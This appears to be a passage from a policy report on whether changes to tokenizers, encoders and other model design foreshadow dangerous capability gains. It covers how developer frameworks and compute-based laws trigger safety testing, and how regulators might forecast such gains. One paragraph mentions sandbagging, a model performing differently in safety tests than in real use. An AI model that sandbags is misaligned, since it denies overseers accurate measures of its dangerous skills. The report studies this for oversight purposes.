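Neither the companies nor US officials saw an immediate threat to the public. The main consequence so far is faster and presumably more expensive preparation. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on December 2 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies supported a faster transition. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but moved the date up to the first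 half of 2027.

### Does cyber skill follow general ability?

Earlier evidence from Anthropic suggests that hacking skill came with better coding rather than from a component built for hacking. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it offered only to a closed group of partners. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports Anthropic's explanation that AI models had become good enough at coding to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

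That makes sense, because finding a security flaw requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing a guess. But a model can be excellent at most language tasks and still lack the letter-level information it needs for spelling. A forecaster who followed coding scores would therefore have had a better chance of predicting gains in cyber skills than in letter counting.

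But this is one developer's account of its own model, and it doesn't rule out design as a cause. "General ability" already includes gains from reasoning before answering and from using tools, and both changed how models work. Tools matter particularly for hacking. In April 2026 OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful cyber risk from ChatGPT Images 2.0 because an image model can't write and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. A language model would also be much less dangerous without tools, even with the same knowledge.

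### Counting the causes

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Visible design change | Other possible causes | Warning beforehand | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged documents | Image generation inside a language model | Undisclosed size and training data | Yes, "fake signs" in 2022 | 70.8% of fake receipts that AppZen flagged; small known losses |
| Voice cloning | Speech as codec tokens | Much more training data | OpenAI tested for it before releasing GPT-4o | No separate count in the official totals |
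| Genome design | Single letters with an architecture for long sequences | Size and broader data | Yes, developers excluded some viruses | Hypothetical |
| Cryptography | None disclosed | Unknown | Related results in July 2026 | No immediate threat; earlier migration |

In three of the four cases, a visible design change plausibly contributed to the gain. None meets the stricter standard of a controlled comparison that isolates the design's effect on the dangerous skill in a released system. Liu and colleagues came closest by swapping the encoder, but they tested their own generators, and GPT-4o's lettering may have improved for other reasons.

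Three out of four is also a poor estimate of how often dangerous gains have a visible design cause, because the sample is so small. If half of all such gains had one, a random sample of four would still include at least three that did 31 percent of the time.

The sample isn't random either. Anyone who studies design changes will hear about VALL-E and Evo precisely because their developers described a new design, while the cryptography discoveries stand out as a counterexample. Suppose a share *s* of all dangerous gains has a visible design cause, and such gains are *k* times as likely as others to become examples. The expected share among the examples is then

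*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

A result of 75 percent is consistent with a true share of 75 percent if there was no selection (*k* = 1), 50 percent if *k* = 3, or 20 percent if *k* = 12. Nobody knows *k*, so the four cases can't show whether most dangerous gains have a visible cause or few do.

A fairer count would choose the list of gains before looking at their causes, possibly from developers' announcements of new risks. Six such announcements are relevant to these cases: OpenAI's documents on GPT-4o, GPT-4o's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5; Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview; and the joint statement on cryptography. Only the two GPT-4o documents connect the new risks to a new way of handling sound or images. OpenAI mainly cites greater realism for the two later image models, and Anthropic cites coding ability for Mythos Preview.

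Two out of six is much lower than three out of four, but this list is biased in the other direction, because a developer can change an architecture, tokenizer or training method without announcing it. The gain then appears to have no design cause. Depending on what the companies left out, the true number for these six announcements could be anywhere from two to six.

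## How could a developer or regulator anticipate the next such gain?

A design change can serve as a warning only if it leads somebody to test the new model for dangerous skills. The main company policies and laws base testing on the release of a new model, a judgment that a model has become more capable, or the amount of computation used in training. None of them lists a new tokenizer or text encoder as a reason for testing, but a new tokenizer often leads to testing anyway because it usually comes with a new model.

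### What triggers a safety evaluation today

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A new tokenizer would therefore prompt an early analysis only if Anthropic noticed a large gain, and a gain in one narrow skill might not be enough.

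A 2024 version of the policy had a more mechanical trigger, requiring comprehensive testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of improvements made following the main training run. Effective compute treats better methods as if they were extra computation, so tripling both computation and efficiency counts as a ninefold increase. This measure includes design changes, but it counts only their average benefit. The estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues puts the total efficiency gain from better tokenizers at a factor of 1.68, far below the fourfold threshold. The spelling information that Rabe and colleagues added to embeddings counts as an increase by a factor of only about 1.09, despite its large effect on letter counting.

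Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same large training run. A model trained from scratch with a new tokenizer would therefore count as new and require the full assessment. A model converted to a new tokenizer, as Olmo 3 was when it became Bolmo, would probably count as a version of the old one.

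Google first checks later versions for material gains, partly by looking at size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. A narrow gain barely changes these measures. Google may also run light versions of its tests for specific dangers, which would be more likely to detect a narrow gain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the broadest trigger of the three, covering any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model released externally, major new features, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains. The last example is somewhat circular, since someone has to notice the gain before it can trigger the tests that would measure it. But OpenAI also commits to testing during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest a possible severe risk before release.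 A forecast based on a new encoder or tokenizer could trigger this earlier testing.

These rules are changing. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, and developers use it to teach step-by-step reasoning, which is one way that models worked around the limits of their tokenizers. The proposal would therefore cover this kind of training, but a new tokenizer would not trigger it.

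### Laws based on computation

Company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though regulators can also designate models below that threshold. Changing a model's tokenizer without changing its training compute can't move it across either threshold.

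Developers of models already above the threshold have further duties. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but large developers set their own criteria for "substantially". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a risk assessment before release and an update when a model's capabilities change materially.

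The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient towards those who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute for the modification. A conversion that used as little compute as Bolmo's would fall far below that threshold, even for a much more capable open model.

The table shows what would happen if a new tokenizer left a frontier model's compute and average ability unchanged. The rows for the two laws apply to a model that is already above the compute threshold.

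| Rule | Model retrained with a new tokenizer | Existing model converted by its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Next regular risk report | Next regular risk report |
| Google's framework | Full assessment before release | Full assessment only if Google finds a material gain |
| OpenAI's framework | Tests before release | Tests if the gain is unexpectedly large or a threshold is plausibly within reach |
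| EU code of practice | Risk assessment before release | Update if capabilities change materially |
| California's SB 53 | Public report at release | Public report if the developer considers the change substantial |

One US rule distinguished between models by type of data. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold covered small specialized models, which can be dangerous in ways that large general ones aren't, but it still used computation to measure danger. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

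The choice of tokenizer could even have determined whether the order applied. At roughly six operations per parameter and token, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 2.4 trillion letters if it reads DNA one letter at a time. Training it on the same text in fixed groups of six letters would take about a sixth of the computation, well below the threshold. The order would have applied to the single-letter model because it used more computation, without anyone having judged it more dangerous.

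### Six steps towards a forecast

A developer or regulator who wants an earlier warning could combine the methods that revealed the obstacles to spelling, lettering and arithmetic:

1. List dangerous skills that current models lack.
2. Use the pattern of errors to find the cause of each failure.
3. Try a fix in a small model.
4. Estimate what the fix would cost developers to adopt.
5. Look for other routes to the same skill.
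6. Test again after every representation change.

Companies' descriptions of possible threats are a good source for the list. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages and tests models on each. Testing the stages separately is useful because one weak stage can hold back the whole process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project has five independent stages, and a model helps adequately 95 percent of the time with four of them but only 5 percent of the time with the fifth. It would help adequately with the whole project 4 percent of the time. If a design change raised the fifth stage's rate to 95 percent, the rate for the whole project would rise to 77 percent.

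A list of skills to track fails if it omits the one that matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which excludes faking receipts. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, whereas Google tracks harmful manipulation. OpenAI's own lists also differ from each other. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes manipulation and counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

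Error patterns can reveal a cause when they show which information a model has and which it lacks, as happened when image generators produced signs reading "fighted". However, different causes can produce the same error. A model can miscount letters because it lacks the word's spelling or because it adds badly, and a forecaster who assumes the wrong cause will watch for the wrong fix.

Dangerous skills are harder to forecast because a model may refuse a task that it could do. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse. It also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If a model is sandbagging, there may be no bottleneck to find, and the skill could appear without any design change.

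Researchers can check whether a suspected bottleneck is real by trying the fix in a small model. For dangerous skills, they should use a harmless task with the same structure, to avoid creating the ability they are worried about. The harmless task may be a poor substitute, and results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. Even so, measuring the tokenizer's properties can't replace running the trial.

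The resources a change requires affect when developers adopt it. Companies have a strong reason to avoid pure byte-level language models, which are slow, but much less reason to avoid an addition that takes little extra compute, like the second encoder in Liu and colleagues' hybrid. Even so, developers don't always adopt changes that take little compute. Qwen 3.5, for example, omits wider eigenvalue ranges. Developers also have reasons that outsiders can't see, such as the work of rebuilding software around a new component.

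A forecaster looking for other routes to the skill should consider at least more scale, targeted training data, longer reasoning and tools, and can test some of these on existing models. If a few thousand training examples or a longer written answer is enough to produce the skill, a redesign isn't necessary, as was the case with letter counting. The forecaster can still miss a route that nobody has invented yet, as one in early 2023 could easily have missed reasoning models.

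Retesting after a representation change checks the forecast against the finished system. Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change, for example by comparing two models' token counts for the same text. But testing only after representation changes would have missed the gains from o1, so new training methods, reasoning settings and tools should also trigger tests.

The tests must also give the model a fair chance to succeed. In a self-review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including prompts for step-by-step reasoning. A test without such prompts could have missed a skill that users could easily bring out.

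### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any of a developer's products will have a dangerous skill within two years. The numbers here are invented. The regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer will adopt a redesign that removes the bottleneck. The regulator puts the chance that the skill will appear at 90 percent with the redesign, and at 60 percent by other routes without it.

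Write *a* for the chance of adoption, *s* for the chance of success with the redesign and *r* for the chance of success without it. The forecast is

*P* = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *r* = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63.

The other routes contribute 54 of the 63 percentage points. A forecaster who identified the bottleneck correctly but considered only the redesign would have estimated 9 percent. People who expected garbled lettering to last until image generators adopted character-aware encoders made a similar mistake.

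The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Redesign certain to work, instead of 90% likely | 64% |
| Adoption 20% likely, instead of 10% | 66% |
| Success by other routes 40% likely, instead of 60% | 45% |
| Success by other routes 80% likely, instead of 60% | 81% |

The regulator would learn much more by studying the other routes than by gathering better laboratory evidence that the redesign works, which would hardly change this forecast. It could, for instance, give a current model extra training on a harmless version of the task. The other routes' chance of success is also the hardest number to estimate, because it combines several known methods with some that don't exist yet.

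Knowing the developer's plans would also help. If the developer has decided to adopt the redesign, the forecast rises to 90 percent, and if it has ruled the redesign out, the forecast falls to 60 percent. The developer can therefore make a better forecast than an outsider with the same technical knowledge. If the other routes to the gain had only, say, a 5 percent chance of working, knowing the plans would matter far more, because the forecast would be 90 percent with the redesign and 5 percent without it.

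### False alarms

Most design changes don't make a model dangerous, so a system that reacts to all of them will raise many false alarms. Imagine 100 changes, of which two produce a dangerous gain. A screening method that catches both but also flags a tenth of the harmless changes will raise about 12 alarms, and only two of them will be real. (These numbers are invented too.)

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm sets off. Developers will soon look for ways to avoid an alarm that stops a release for months. But if an alarm starts an automated test that takes a day, ten false alarms are acceptable in exchange for two early warnings. OpenAI already runs automated tests on every covered model and adds slower studies, such as laboratory work by outside experts, where it needs more evidence. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has also treated models as having crossed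 a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, so it already accepts some false alarms.

Preparation that costs more than a test can still be worthwhile when the danger is fairly unlikely. If a missed danger would cost ten times as much as preparing for it, and preparation would prevent the harm, preparing is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 10 percent likely. In the invented example, about 17 percent of alarms are real, so an alarm would justify preparing.

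Frequent testing can lower the quality of the tests, though. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. Each alarm should therefore lead only to tests of the skills that the design change could plausibly affect. For example, a new way of grouping digits is a reason to test long calculations, but doesn't justify repeating every test of persuasion or biology.

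### Secrecy about architecture

Developers of leading models often keep their architectures secret, so outsiders may not learn about a representation change until long after release, if at all. Anthropic may withhold technical details from its public risk reports to protect intellectual property. Outside reviewers get much fuller versions, but they must not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

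Regulators can learn about a model's design without public disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their architecture and give the documentation to the authorities on request. A narrower rule could require developers to notify the regulator confidentially whenever they change a tokenizer, an encoder or the way a model represents sound or images, and to list the tests they ran after the change. Developers would disclose much less this way than in a full description of the design.

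Confidential reporting still relies on developers to describe their changes honestly and to recognize which ones matter. It also doesn't cover people who modify open models on their own computers. They don't have to notify anyone if the rules set the threshold as high as a third of the original model's training compute.

### Publishing a bottleneck

Explaining why models lack a dangerous skill may also reveal how to give it to them. Liu and colleagues published both a warning about fake signs and the encoder that made accurate lettering easier. Publishing was reasonable in that case because lettering has many legitimate uses and several companies were already trying to improve it. Publishing how to remove a bottleneck would be harder to defend if the bottleneck mainly kept models from designing toxins.

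Forecasters can warn of a gain without publishing how to produce it. They could publish the skill, the probability and the date, and share the mechanism only with developers and officials who need it. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons and to share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

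Keeping the cause of a predicted gain secret makes the forecast harder to check, because the public can score the direction and the date but can't tell whether the forecaster identified the right cause. The forecaster could give the full forecast to a trusted third party when it is made and publish it once the information is no longer dangerous. Information about some bottlenecks may always be dangerous, and the public would then have to trust the third party's verdict.

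### Why not just test more often?

Developers might not need forecasts if they tested every new model for every dangerous skill. Direct tests measure the finished system, whatever combination of design, data and scale produced it, so they don't depend on the weakest number in the worked forecast. When a test is quick, safe and accurate, it is better evidence than a forecast.

But someone has to decide which tests to write. Running OpenAI's tests more often would not have measured its image models' ability to forge documents, because the tests had no forgery category. Understanding a design change can help identify a missing test. For example, if an image generator can follow long written instructions and edit uploaded pictures, someone should test whether it can forge a receipt.

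Testing also happens only at intervals, and safeguards take time to build. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This works if the skill improves gradually enough to be detected between the two levels. A new encoder or tokenizer could raise the skill from well below the alert threshold to above the critical level in a single release.

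Anthropic had the same problem with the safety margin in its original policy, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic conceded that its methods couldn't confidently predict such margins. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. A margin measured in compute gives little protection against an abrupt gain from a design change.

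Early warning helps most when a test result would come too late to act on. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also has OpenAI start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then confirmed this with more tests. The forecast gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely before it had a definite result.
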